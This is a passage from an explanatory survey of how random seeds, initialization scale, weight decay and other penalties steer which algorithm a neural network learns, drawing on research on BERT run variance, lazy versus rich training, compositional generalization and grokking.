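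Li and colleagues tested whether these heads carry out the Nested rule by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. In networks with heads that always favour violations, this weakened Nested behaviour, as expected if the heads carry out the rule. But most flagged networks had a different type of head, which favours violations only if the whole string ends with a count below zero. Networks in which such heads were active on the test strings followed Nested *more* closely after the intervention, so these heads had been weakening Nested behaviour even though their presence predicts it. Accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6 points on average, so ordinary strings alone would hardly have revealed either effect.

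A transformer doesn't need such heads to check nesting, since Wen and colleagues showed that it can do so with completely uniform attention. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be by-products of learning Nested, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Either way, a signature can identify an algorithm without being part of it. Such a signature is convenient for measuring base rates but risky for steering, because a training choice that acts directly on attention might produce the heads without the Nested rule. The model's outputs are safer evidence when test strings can separate the rules.

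### The same variation in language models

Large differences between runs also appear in language models trained on ordinary text. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary held-out examples.

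McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs designed so that shortcuts give the wrong answer. For example, "The nurse thanked the pilot" does not imply "the pilot thanked the nurse", but a model that only checks for shared words will predict that it does. Accuracy on pairs of this kind ranged from 0% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the first sentence was in the passive voice, all 100 copies failed almost completely.

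Some of the variation in any test score comes from the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates how much, using 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase task. For the smaller model, the standard deviation was 0.80 points for test scores but only 0.21 for underlying accuracy. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation in its scores came from differences in accuracy between runs. The choice of test examples cannot explain the results of McCoy and colleagues, since even a test of 100 sentences would add a standard deviation of at most 5 points.

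More recent experiments measure whether a model acquires a skill at all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 80 copies of the open language model Qwen2.5, each with its last attention layer and output layer randomly reset. They continued training each copy on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. At 0.5 billion weights, the copies split into two groups. One stayed near 0% accuracy because it never learned the answer format, and the other reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. Loss on the training text did not split this way. At 1.5 billion weights, all 80 copies learned the format.

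*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Pythia models could continue a repeated sequence. It used ten full pretraining runs for each model size instead of resetting layers. Some seeds of the smaller models never learned the skill, while all ten succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million weights. Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%, so seeds may still matter at those sizes. The skill also appeared at different times in different runs, together with attention patterns suited to the task. Copying those patterns into the checkpoint just before the skill appeared gave that checkpoint most of the ability.

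These results show that chance affects what language models learn, but they don't clearly show two algorithms that do equally well. A model that hasn't learned the answer format is worse at the task. The BERT experiment comes closer to a generalization tie, but it measured only the models' behaviour and doesn't identify their algorithms.

### Sensitivity to tiny changes

Changing the seed changes every starting weight or the whole order of the data, but much smaller changes can also lead training to a different solution. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier for a while, copied it, changed the copy slightly, and continued training both on the same data in the same order. They measured the loss along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. A rise in the middle, called a barrier, means the networks ended in different low-loss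 regions, or basins.

At the start of training, changing a single weight reliably led to a barrier. The same changes had much less effect after 0.5% of training, and by the halfway point a change had to be about a tenth the size of the initial weights to have any effect. Wider, shallower networks and a slower increase in the learning rate (the size of the training steps) reduced the early sensitivity but did not remove it.

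Kwok and colleagues checked whether the two networks differed only in the order of their neurons. Reordering the neurons to match did not lower the barrier, and the networks' internal activations also differed. They conclude that the networks compute different functions, although they can't rule out that a better matching method would find a connection.

Pretraining generally made later training more stable, but for language models, more pretraining sometimes made it less stable. Training can also be sensitive to small changes well after it starts. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, changed the weights of a small language model by a nominal 0.00001 at step 2,000 of 5,000. After 200 more steps on the same data, the model's top choice for the next word or word fragment differed in 35.7% of cases, with almost no change in loss. On one benchmark, 28 of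 200 answers changed while accuracy stayed at exactly 56%. The same change at step 4,000 altered none of those answers. In a model with more than a billion weights, such changes altered only about 2% of top choices.

The learning rate may explain much of this sensitivity. Across ten checkpoints, it had a correlation of 0.98 with how far the runs separated. The changed predictions were also concentrated where the model's top options were nearly tied, so a third of predictions can change without the algorithm changing.

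Different weights are even weaker evidence of different algorithms. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) examines three small transformers trained from different seeds to predict a simple random process. In each one, a three-dimensional set of activation patterns is enough to do the task, and removing it drops accuracy to chance. The three sets hold the same information in different coordinates. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a case that is harder to classify, in which the model from one seed was about as accurate as the others but relied on attention in the first layer instead of the second.

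Because runs are this sensitive, reusing a seed in a steering experiment does not control for chance. If altering one weight can change which algorithm a run learns, so can a new penalty or optimizer, even one that leaves the odds of each algorithm unchanged. Researchers have to train many runs under each condition and compare the share that learn each algorithm, rather than rely on a few pairs with the same seed.

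### Discrete choices or a continuum?

Li and colleagues describe rule-following as categorical. Their networks do form clusters, but many follow neither rule consistently. Of the 90 three-layer networks, 20 scored below 10%, 13 scored at least 90%, and 57 scored in between. Most two-layer networks also had intermediate scores.

Some intermediate scores may come from runs that have not settled on one rule. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained transformers to turn statements into questions. For "The dog will chase the cat that can climb", moving the first auxiliary verb and moving the main one give the same question, since "will" is both. For "The dog that can bark will sleep", moving the main auxiliary gives "Will the dog that can bark sleep?", while moving the first gives "Can the dog that bark will sleep?" The mix of training sentences affected which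 rule a run learned, but with every mix, runs whose test accuracy had settled ended at either 0% or 100%. The intermediate scores came from runs that were still switching between the rules.

Scoring answers as right or wrong can exaggerate such splits, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the question task with 80 seeds and also measured the loss, which varies smoothly. Six-layer networks still formed separate groups, but three-layer networks formed a single group around 70%, apparently because they were too small to learn either rule fully.

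Conversely, a spread of scores can hide distinct groups. On the pairs with subject and object swapped, the accuracies of the 100 BERT copies look like a continuum, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. But *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that dividing the same models by their scores on shared-word pairs gives nearly the same two groups as dividing them by loss basin.

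The amount of variation also depends on the task. Gatmiry and colleagues found that their sorting networks fell cleanly into two groups, but that networks of the same kind, trained to make up a sum of money from a set of coins, varied much more continuously in how much they relied on the second attention step. The two-layer sorters also differed among themselves. Without the second step, most could still find the next number if it was only one higher, but a minority could not.

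When outcomes form a continuum, the base rate depends on the cutoff researchers choose. Of the 270 parentheses networks, 28 count as Nested if the cutoff is 90%, but only three if it is 100%. Researchers therefore need to fix the cutoff before comparing training recipes, or compare the whole distributions of scores.

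## Initialization

Changing a single starting weight can lead to a different solution, so choosing the starting weights is an obvious way to try to steer training. The simplest property to choose is their typical size, called the initialization scale.

### Lazy and rich training

Suppose a network computes β as w₊² − w₋², and training has to raise β from 0 to 2. If w₊ and w₋ both start at 10, changing each by half a percent, to about 10.05 and 9.95, is enough. If both start at 0.01, w₊ has to grow to about 1.41, which is 141 times its starting size. The sensitivity of β to a small change in w₊ is 2w₊, which stays near 20 with the large start but grows from 0.02 to 2.8 with the small one.

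Training with large starting weights is called lazy. Small relative changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, so the sensitivity of the output to each weight hardly changes. These sensitivities act as fixed features, and the network behaves like a linear model built on features set by its random starting weights. Training with small starting weights is called rich. The weights must change a lot to fit the data, and the features change with them to suit it.

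### The diagonal linear network

*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) derives the whole transition between the kernel and rich regimes for a diagonal linear network, in which each input has its own weights. The network's output is the sum of βᵢ·xᵢ, where βᵢ = w₊ᵢ² − w₋ᵢ², so it can represent the same functions as ordinary linear regression. Every w₊ᵢ and w₋ᵢ starts at the same value α, so each βᵢ starts at zero however large α is.

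The earlier example with inputs (1, 2) and the right answer 5 shows how this works. With the error r and the loss ½·r² as before, very small steps of gradient descent change the weights at the rates

dw₊ᵢ/dt = −2r·xᵢ·w₊ᵢ and dw₋ᵢ/dt = 2r·xᵢ·w₋ᵢ.

Each weight grows or shrinks in proportion to its own size, so its path is exponential. Let s be −4 times the error accumulated over training. Then w₊ᵢ = α·exp(s·xᵢ/2) and w₋ᵢ = α·exp(−s·xᵢ/2), which gives

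βᵢ = α²·(exp(s·xᵢ) − exp(−s·xᵢ)) = 2α²·sinh(s·xᵢ).

Training stops when β₁ + 2β₂ = 5, and this fixes s. Solving for several starting sizes gives:

| Starting size α | Final (β₁, β₂) | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 5.01 | 2.96 |
| 0.5 | (0.66, 2.17) | 5.15 | 2.83 |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | 5.89 | 2.58 |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | 6.21 | 2.51 |

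A large initialization leads to the solution with the smallest L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). As the initialization gets smaller, the solution approaches (0, 2.5), which has the smallest L1 norm (the sum of absolute values).

Woodworth and colleagues also found what training minimizes in between. Rearranging the last formula gives arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²) = s·xᵢ. At the lowest point of a penalty along the line of solutions, the penalty's slopes must be proportional to the inputs, so a penalty whose slope is arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²) has its minimum exactly where training ends. Integrating the slope gives the penalty

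Q(β) = α²·Σ q(βᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

When α is large, the slope is nearly proportional to βᵢ, as it is for a sum of squares. When α is tiny, the slope is close to log(1/α²) for positive weights of any size, as it is for a sum of absolute values. With more training examples, a weighted sum of their inputs replaces s·xᵢ and the argument still holds. The loss doesn't include Q, so this bias is implicit, and the starting scale controls it.

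Reaching the L1 end can require extremely small starting weights. In the example, α ≈ 0.016 makes the first weight 1% of the second. If the second input were 1.1 instead of 2, the same ratio would need α ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Woodworth and colleagues prove that some problems need exponentially small starting weights to reach the L1 end, while moderately large ones are enough to reach the L2 end. Training from tiny weights is also slow, because the gradient approaches zero as all the weights do. Deeper networks, which multiply three or more weights together, approach the L1 solution at much less extreme scales. Wider networks need smaller starting weights to leave the lazy regime.

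Woodworth and colleagues saw a similar transition in ordinary networks. They trained a network with 5,000 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, and it fitted the training data perfectly at every initialization scale. Test error was about 1.4% at up to twice the standard scale and about 2.4% at 50 times that scale or more. Training only the output layer, which leaves the random features fixed, gave 2.7%. Scale therefore affected generalization, but these results don't show which algorithms the networks learned.

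### Two rules for a pair of instructions

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) name the candidate algorithms in their experiment, reported in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*. The networks read nine items, two of which are neighbouring instructions called anchors. The network has to apply both anchors to the number just before them, called the key, and ignore the other six items. Anchor 1 means add 5, anchor 2 add 1, anchor 3 subtract 2, and anchor 4 subtract 8.

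The four anchors form 16 ordered pairs. In training, 14 of these follow the composition rule. The pair (3, 4) has a conflicting answer, the key minus 6 instead of the key minus 10, and (4, 3) never appears. For a key of 50, the answers are:

| Anchor pair | Answer by composition | Answer in training |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 50 + 5 + 1 = 56 | 56 |
| (2, 1) | 50 + 1 + 5 = 56 | 56 |
| (3, 4) | 50 − 2 − 8 = 40 | 44 |
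| (4, 3) | 50 − 8 − 2 = 40 | None |

A network that composes the two instructions and memorizes (3, 4) as an exception will output 40 for the unseen pair. A network that treats each pair as a single instruction, regardless of order, will output 44. Zhang and colleagues call these the inferential and symmetric solutions. Both fit the training data because every other pair gives the same result in either order.

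They varied the scale by drawing each layer's starting weights with a standard deviation of 1/d^γ, where d is the number of inputs to the layer. They call γ the initialization rate, and a higher rate means smaller weights. For d = 400, the standard deviation is 0.05 at γ = 0.5 and about 0.008 at γ = 0.8.

Their phase diagram plots the networks' answers to (4, 3) against γ and the number of layers. It has three regions:

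- With small starting weights, networks tend to compose the instructions and answer 40.
- With larger weights, they give the symmetric answer, 44, with nearly 100% accuracy in much of this region.
- With large weights and many layers, networks generalize poorly even to new examples of the pairs seen in training, with accuracy below 90%.

Scale therefore selects between the rules only within a limited range. The diagram also doesn't show how often a setting would produce each rule under one fixed recipe. For each of three seeds, Zhang and colleagues tried nine learning rates, kept the highest score for each of the two answers separately, and averaged over the seeds, so a high score shows only that a setting can produce a rule at a favourable learning rate. As a check, they trained the larger GPT-2 architecture on the same task, with four runs per setting, and found the same trend over a narrower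 range of γ.

The networks' internals support the description of two algorithms. In a two-layer symmetric network, the first attention step combines the two anchors at the last position, where (3, 4) and (4, 3) end up with nearly the same activations. The second step brings in the key. In a two-layer composing network, the first step carries the key to each anchor, and the second collects the results. The networks also differ on inputs that share an answer, such as key 36 with anchors (3, 3) and key 30 with anchors (2, 2), which both lead to 32. After the second attention step, the activations for these two inputs are nearly parallel in the composing network but not in the symmetric one.

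### Why small weights might favour composition

Zhang and colleagues propose that a network with small starting weights gains capacity gradually and stops when it has enough to fit the data. Composition requires four single-anchor functions and, in this experiment, one exception. The symmetric solution requires ten mappings, one for each unordered pair, so composition needs less capacity. A network with larger starting weights has enough capacity for the ten mappings from the beginning, and one with very large starting weights can memorize individual examples.

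Composing networks look simpler inside. In the first attention layer, the weights of different neurons point in only a few directions, a pattern called condensation. The embeddings also arrange the numbers in a regular order. Symmetric networks show neither pattern. This fits the proposal but doesn't establish the cause, since small starting weights could produce both condensation and composition without one causing the other.

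A follow-up paper, *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), tested a prediction of the proposal by changing the answers for more and more pairs so that they broke the composition rule. If small starting weights favour composition, each exception should slow training, whereas a network that memorizes pairs should hardly be affected. The results matched this prediction over nine runs per setting.

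The follow-up also removed both (3, 4) and (4, 3) from training, so that no example contradicted composition. With weight decay fixed at 0.01, GPT-2 networks fell into three phases depending on the size of their starting weights. Networks with the largest starting weights did poorly even on new examples of familiar pairs. Those with intermediate weights handled familiar pairs but not the two unseen ones, and those with the smallest weights handled both kinds. Within the middle phase, smaller starting weights made the networks more likely to give the same answer for (3, 4) and (4, 3), even when that answer was wrong.

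The researchers blocked information from the second anchor to look for the intermediate step of composition. The outputs of networks in the last phase then depended mainly on the result of the first instruction, so different keys and anchors with the same intermediate result gave similar outputs. Networks in the middle phase showed little of this similarity. The test is useful evidence because it doesn't rely on the starting scale or on the answers to unseen pairs.

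### Results on more realistic tasks

Zhang and colleagues also tried small starting weights on tasks closer to practical use, with mostly favourable results:

| Task | Result with smaller starting weights |
|---|---|
| Generating images of coloured shapes | Networks drew a circle for an unseen combination of size, colour and shape, where the default scale gave a triangle |
| SCAN and COGS, two language tasks with new combinations of familiar parts | Better generalization, with stronger weight decay as well |
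| Adding numbers up to 999, with both numbers from 400 to 600 left out of training | Generally better accuracy on the missing region |
| Predicting code and encyclopedia text, with GPT-2 Medium and 40 billion tokens (words or word fragments) | Better prediction of the text |

On COGS, both recipes did about equally well on in-distribution tests, exceeding 99% after 20,000 training examples, but the gap between them on new kinds of combinations remained large. The SCAN and COGS comparisons changed scale and weight decay together, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed. Better text prediction is even weaker evidence about the algorithm, since a model can improve in many ways. Zhang and colleagues examined mechanisms only in small networks on synthetic data, and they warn that a stronger preference for reasoning may weaken a model's memory for facts.

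### Where scale stops working

Even on the anchor task, the same initialization scale can lead to different rules depending on other training settings. In three-layer networks at γ = 0.5, Zhang and colleagues obtained more composition by raising the learning rate and weight decay within a certain range. They left both (3, 4) and (4, 3) out of training in these experiments because the conflicting answer made training unstable at high learning rates.

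*Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) challenges the advice that smaller starting weights are better. In Ali's version of the task, eight anchors each rearrange 16 symbols at random, and the network trains on 45 of the 64 pairs. Without weight decay, accuracy on the unseen pairs was 13–17% at every initialization scale tested. With too much weight decay, the network also failed at moderate and large scales. The best average accuracy, 90%, came from moderate weight decay and starting weights at 0.8 times a common default.

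Ali then trained 12 seeds at each of several scales. At 1.1 times the default, all 12 networks reached at least 84% on unseen pairs, but at half the default only eight exceeded 50%. Chance would produce a gap this large about one time in eleven, so this comparison is weak by itself, although averages over the wider grid of settings show the same trend. Ali's analysis of a simplified network predicts that composition develops more slowly from smaller weights but memorization does not, and the number of training steps was fixed, so some of the failed runs may have needed more time. In a layer with 64 inputs, half the default corresponds to γ ≈ 0.67, which is a larger initialization than the γ = 0.8 that Zhang and colleagues examined.

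The benefit also depends on the task. Ali's two-layer transformers never learned to generalize on SCAN under any weight decay schedule, although Ali used a different command from the one Zhang and colleagues left out of combinations.

For sorting, changing the overall scale of the starting weights is a poor way to steer which algorithm the model learns. When Gatmiry and colleagues made all the starting weights very small, each algorithm appeared in about half the runs. Very large weights gave almost only the one-layer algorithm, and intermediate scales gave no predictable pattern. Changing the *relative* scale of the two layers did work. This is a reason not to apply the diagonal network's theory too directly, because in that network the relative sizes of the starting weights stop mattering as the overall scale approaches zero.

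### Starting weights with a built-in bias

The full set of starting weights can carry much more specific information than their scale, which is a single number. There is no general method for turning a desired bias into starting weights, and *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) lists finding one as future work. One workaround is to find the weights through another round of training.

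Meta-learning does this by practising on many related tasks. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, used a method called Meta-SGD to train 430 models. For each practice task, it takes starting weights θ, makes one update on a few examples,

θ′ = θ − a ⊙ ∇L(θ),

and measures the loss of θ′ on other examples of the same task. Here ∇L(θ) is the gradient and a holds a separate step size for every weight (⊙ means multiplying entry by entry). An outer round of gradient descent adjusts both θ and a to lower that loss across all the tasks. The learned bias therefore lies partly in the step sizes and not only in the starting weights.

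The researchers compared four architectures: plain layered networks, convolutional networks (designed for images), LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) and transformers. In one test, a network received ten labelled objects and had to infer a logical rule about features such as colour and shape. After 200 training steps from random weights, accuracy ranged from 77.5% to 85.9%, depending on the architecture and on whether the objects appeared as pictures or strings of bits. After a single step from meta-learned weights, the range narrowed to 93.5% to 94.7%, which means the starting weights had almost erased the differences between architectures.

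This worked much less well on tasks unlike the practice ones. Bencomo and colleagues also had networks infer a modulus from noisy examples of a number's remainder. Practice on odd moduli prepared them fairly well for even ones, with mean squared errors below 2.5. But after practice on moduli from 1 to 20, errors on moduli from 21 to 40 exceeded 50 for every architecture. When given all 100 possible inputs as bits, the meta-learned LSTM had an error of 113, while one trained for ten steps from random weights had an error of 22, so the built-in bias was strong enough to do harm. Plots of one LSTM's predictions show it fitting curves like those of the smaller moduli even when the examples clearly didn't match them. These tests compare accuracy, so they don't show whether different architectures with the same bias also use the same algorithm.

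A more direct approach is to transplant part of an algorithm from a trained network. In *Instilling Inductive Biases with Subnetworks*, Zhang, Lepori and Pavlick (2023) trained transformers to compute a + ab modulo 7, for a and b from 0 to 999. They then kept the trained weights fixed and learned a mask that set some of them to zero, so that the remaining subnetwork computed only ab. They copied the subnetwork's weights into a new network and froze them, gave all the other weights random values, and trained the network to compute a² + ab modulo 7.

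The new training data included 1,000 examples in which a and b were equal. These can't distinguish a² + ab from 2a², 2b² or a² + b². Modulo 7, all four formulas give 4 when a = b = 3, but they give 3, 4, 1 and 6 when a = 3 and b = 5. The researchers then measured how many examples with independently chosen a and b the network needed to learn the intended formula. With 1,000 such examples, networks with the transplant were nearly perfect, while networks trained from scratch averaged 50.6%.

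The transplant contained about 3–7% of the weights, yet it worked at least as well as copying the entire first network. Random subnetworks of the same size also helped, but networks that received them needed about six times as much data to reach perfect accuracy. The advantage therefore came largely from which weights the researchers copied. High accuracy shows that the networks learned the intended function, but they may not have computed it with the transplanted product. Freezing the transplant also makes this a stronger intervention than initialization alone, since training could otherwise have overwritten the copied weights.

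The method requires a network that already performs the desired step and a way to find that step inside it. Zhang, Lepori and Pavlick also used transplants outside arithmetic, to make two kinds of image classifier rely more on shape and less on texture, as people do.

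## Weight decay and other penalties

A penalty acts at every training step, whereas starting weights are set only once. The most common penalty is weight decay. In plain gradient descent, it is equivalent to adding λ/2 times the sum of squared weights to the loss, where λ is the decay strength.

### How a penalty breaks a tie

In the two-weight example, where w1 + 2·w2 must equal 5, training from (3, 0) without a penalty ends at (3.4, 0.8) and stays there. That point is the sum of (1, 2) and (2.4, −1.2). Adding any multiple of (2.4, −1.2) to the weights leaves the loss unchanged, so only weight decay acts on that component, shrinking it by a factor of e^(−λt), where t is the number of steps times the step size. With λ = 0.01, the weights are near (1.88, 1.55) at t = 100 and (1.12, 1.94) at t = 300. The network fits its example almost perfectly throughout, while its output for (1, 0) drifts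 from about 3.4 toward 1.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that many networks go through the same two phases when the penalty's strength, λ, is very small. Training first follows the path it would have taken without the penalty. After a time of about 1/λ, it starts to drift along the set of solutions toward smaller weights. The theorem requires that training without the penalty settle at finite weights, which excludes classifiers that can fit their data perfectly, because their weights keep growing. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that networks with smaller weights predict new data better.

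The same reasoning applies to two circuits inside one network. Suppose one circuit has memorized the training answers and another computes them by a general rule, and the right answer needs a logit of 10. Either circuit can supply it, or they can share the work. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, model the cost. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ, so a circuit that contributes w to the logit has a sum of squared weights proportional to w^(2/κ). For illustration, let a contribution of 1 cost 2 for the rule and 5 for memorization:

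| Layers (κ) | All memorized | Half and half | All from the rule | Cheapest split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 175 | 200 | 143, with 7.1 from the rule and 2.9 from memory |
| 2 | 50 | 35 | 20 | All from the rule |
| 3 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 9.3 | All from the rule |

The rule always has a lower penalty than memorization, but the penalty doesn't always eliminate the memorizing circuit. With one layer, the network with the lowest penalty uses both. With three layers, if a network has only memorized, shifting 0.6 of the logit to the rule raises the penalty from 23.2 to 23.7. Only larger shifts lower it, so weight decay alone can't move the network from memorization to the rule.

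### Grokking and the critical data size

Varma and colleagues use this argument to explain grokking. In their account, a network groks if the general rule takes longer to learn than memorization but is more efficient, meaning it produces the same logits with smaller weights. The network memorizes first, and weight decay then shifts the network toward the rule. They simulated this with two lookup tables of adjustable strength. The test loss never fell when they made the rule less efficient, and it fell immediately when they made the rule as quick to learn as memorization.

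The weight decay penalty for memorization grows with every training example, while the penalty for a rule that already covers the new examples stays the same. If memorizing adds 1 unit of penalty per 100 examples and the rule's penalty is 15 units, the two are equal at 1,500 examples. Varma and colleagues call this point the critical dataset size. Doubling λ, the strength of the decay, doubles both penalties and leaves the crossing point at 1,500, so the theory predicts that the critical size does not depend on λ.

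The account was tested on one-layer transformers that add numbers modulo 113. Networks trained on random labels were used to measure how large the weights must be for pure memorization. For the addition rule, the same measurement used networks that were trained on large datasets and produced their logits almost entirely through the periodic computation. As predicted, when the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, and the networks that had learned the rule did not. The weight size needed also varied considerably between seeds, and the most efficient memorizing networks needed smaller weights than the networks that had learned the rule.

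The account also predicts *ungrokking*. If a network that has learned the rule is then trained on a dataset smaller than the critical size, memorization becomes more efficient than the rule, and the network should revert to it. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs and then continued training on subsets of them. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell sharply to near zero. The curves of accuracy against subset size were almost the same for different strengths of weight decay, and the researchers found the same pattern on other tasks. This is good evidence because forgetting usually involves training on new examples, and the researchers had only removed examples.

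The evidence is weaker for *semi-grokking*, in which a network trained on close to the critical dataset size settles on a mixture of both circuits. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least six ended with clearly intermediate test accuracy, such as 83%. The theory allows such mixtures but doesn't require them, and Varma and colleagues suspect that many of these runs would have generalized fully with more training.

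A larger gap in their account, which they acknowledge, is that networks can grok without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent has an implicit bias in the same direction as weight decay and that the two effects add together.

### Weight size, or lazy training?

An earlier explanation, proposed in *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), is that networks generalize best when their weight norm (the L2 norm of all the weights) lies in a "Goldilocks" zone. Above the zone, many solutions fit the training data but generalize poorly. A network with large starting weights quickly finds one of these, and weight decay then slowly lowers its weight norm into the zone. Larger starting weights did induce grokking in the paper's experiments.

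Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested whether the norm has to reach a particular value for a network to grok. They rescaled the weights after every step of training on modular addition to keep the norm at a chosen multiple of the value at which networks normally grok. The networks still generalized, but those with larger norms took longer. Between 0.85 and 1.15 times the normal value, each extra 10% roughly doubled the time. If training ends too soon, this delay can look like permanent failure. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because training soon undid it.

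Grokking doesn't require a falling weight norm either. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and it grokked while its weight norm increased. They argue that the network first fits the data lazily, using its initial features, and generalizes later when those features change. In this account, large starting weights delay generalization because they make training lazy. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant α, called the readout scale, also makes training lazy, so they varied α to test the explanation without changing the starting weights. Raising α lengthened the delay, and lowering it removed the delay.

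Kumar and colleagues found grokking in polynomial regression without a penalty, but Boursier and colleagues know of no regression task that groks without weight decay. The two claims may be compatible, because the networks of Kumar and colleagues memorized imperfectly at first. The remaining error could keep changing the networks' weights, which would stop changing if the regression loss were exactly zero.

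Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, challenge the lazy-to-rich account for transformers. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 and varied several choices, including the position of LayerNorm, an operation that rescales activations to a standard size:

| Change | Effect on the delay before generalization |
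|---|---|
| LayerNorm before the per-position step | Much shorter |
| LayerNorm before both the attention and per-position steps | Shorter, but by less |
| LayerNorm before the attention step | Slightly shorter |
| LayerNorm only on the inputs that set the attention weights | No generalization within 10,000 passes through the data |
| Higher learning rate, or stronger weight decay | Shorter |
| Larger readout scale α, with the learning rate divided by α² | Longer |
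| Larger readout scale α, with the learning rate fixed | Shorter |

The last two rows conflict because of the optimizer. With squared error and plain gradient descent, a larger α makes the gradient grow roughly as α², and Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by α² to compensate. Singh and colleagues used AdamW, which already cancels the gradient's overall size. Dividing the learning rate then only shrinks the steps and weakens weight decay, which AdamW multiplies by the learning rate. At α = 10, both are a hundred times smaller. A longer delay at large α is therefore not evidence of lazy training in these transformers. Their internal features also changed continuously throughout training, which lazy training would not produce. The objection doesn't apply to the polynomial regression, where Kumar and colleagues used plain gradient descent.

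Singh and colleagues also investigated why LayerNorm helps. While memorizing, networks without it relied on the length of the vector entering the per-position step. Removing differences in length raised their training loss sharply at that stage, but less once they generalized. The networks ended with periodic embeddings with or without LayerNorm before either step. LayerNorm's position therefore changed how fast they found a periodic solution, but periodic embeddings alone don't show whether they learned the Clock or the Pizza.

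### When a penalty changes the mechanism

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, looked at individual neurons to see what a penalty changes inside a network. They trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic with some examples mislabeled (35% in their main case). Without a penalty, the networks learned the wrong labels and also answered nearly all new pairs correctly. Some neurons in these networks had periodic weights and others did not. Removing the non-periodic neurons reduced accuracy on the wrong labels but not on the correct ones. Removing the periodic neurons left the network able to reproduce the wrong labels but not to answer new pairs correctly.

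With enough weight decay, nearly all the neurons became periodic, and the networks gave the true answers even to the mislabelled training examples. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, had the same effect. Batch normalization, which standardizes each neuron's activity across a group of examples, also prevented memorization, but the non-periodic neurons remained and the network learned to reduce their output. These methods changed the mechanism the networks learned, but they didn't select between mechanisms that fit the training data equally well, because the resulting networks no longer matched the wrong labels.

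Penalties that favour sparsity can lead to different solutions from weight decay. In the two-weight example, a small penalty on absolute weights moves the network from (3.4, 0.8) to (0, 2.5), whereas weight decay moves it to (1, 2). Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, studied a larger version of this problem, in which most of the true solution's weights are zero. With a penalty on absolute weights, training first fitted the data and later found the true solution, after a delay inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and the penalty's strength. Weight decay alone never found it, whatever the size of the starting weights.

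Notsawo and colleagues found that penalizing either squared or absolute weights could produce grokking on modular addition. When they penalized absolute weights, the sum of squared weights rose. They measured accuracy in these runs, which doesn't establish that the two penalties led to different algorithms.

A penalty can also change how many neurons carry out the same algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31, adding the decay term to the gradient before the optimizer Adam processed it. Judged by the size of their outgoing weights, about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer were effectively in use. In neurons with small gradients, the decay outweighed the gradient. Scaling each neuron's decay to the size of its gradient kept nearly all 256 in use. Dropout also spread the computation over more neurons. All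 the networks that generalized used the same periodic computation, so the number of neurons in a circuit partly reflects how the penalty enters the update.

### Cheap does not mean simple

The rule that regularization favours depends on how the architecture builds functions out of weights, and it need not be the simplest one. If the two-weight network trains the square roots of its weights, as in Zhao's example, weight decay penalizes w1 + w2, the sum of the squares of those roots. With the same data and the same weight decay, the solution with the smallest penalty is then (0, 2.5) instead of (1, 2).

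The same thing happens with standard architectures. *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm* (2021) describes two kinds of network that can represent the same linear functions. In a fully connected network, weight decay penalizes the squared coefficients of the function. In a convolutional network with full-width filters, it penalizes the sum of the sizes of the waves that make up the pattern of coefficients. The patterns (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have the same penalty in the fully connected network, because the squares sum to 1 in both. The first is a mixture of four waves of size 0.5 and the second is a single wave of size 1, so the second pattern's penalty is half as large in the convolutional network.

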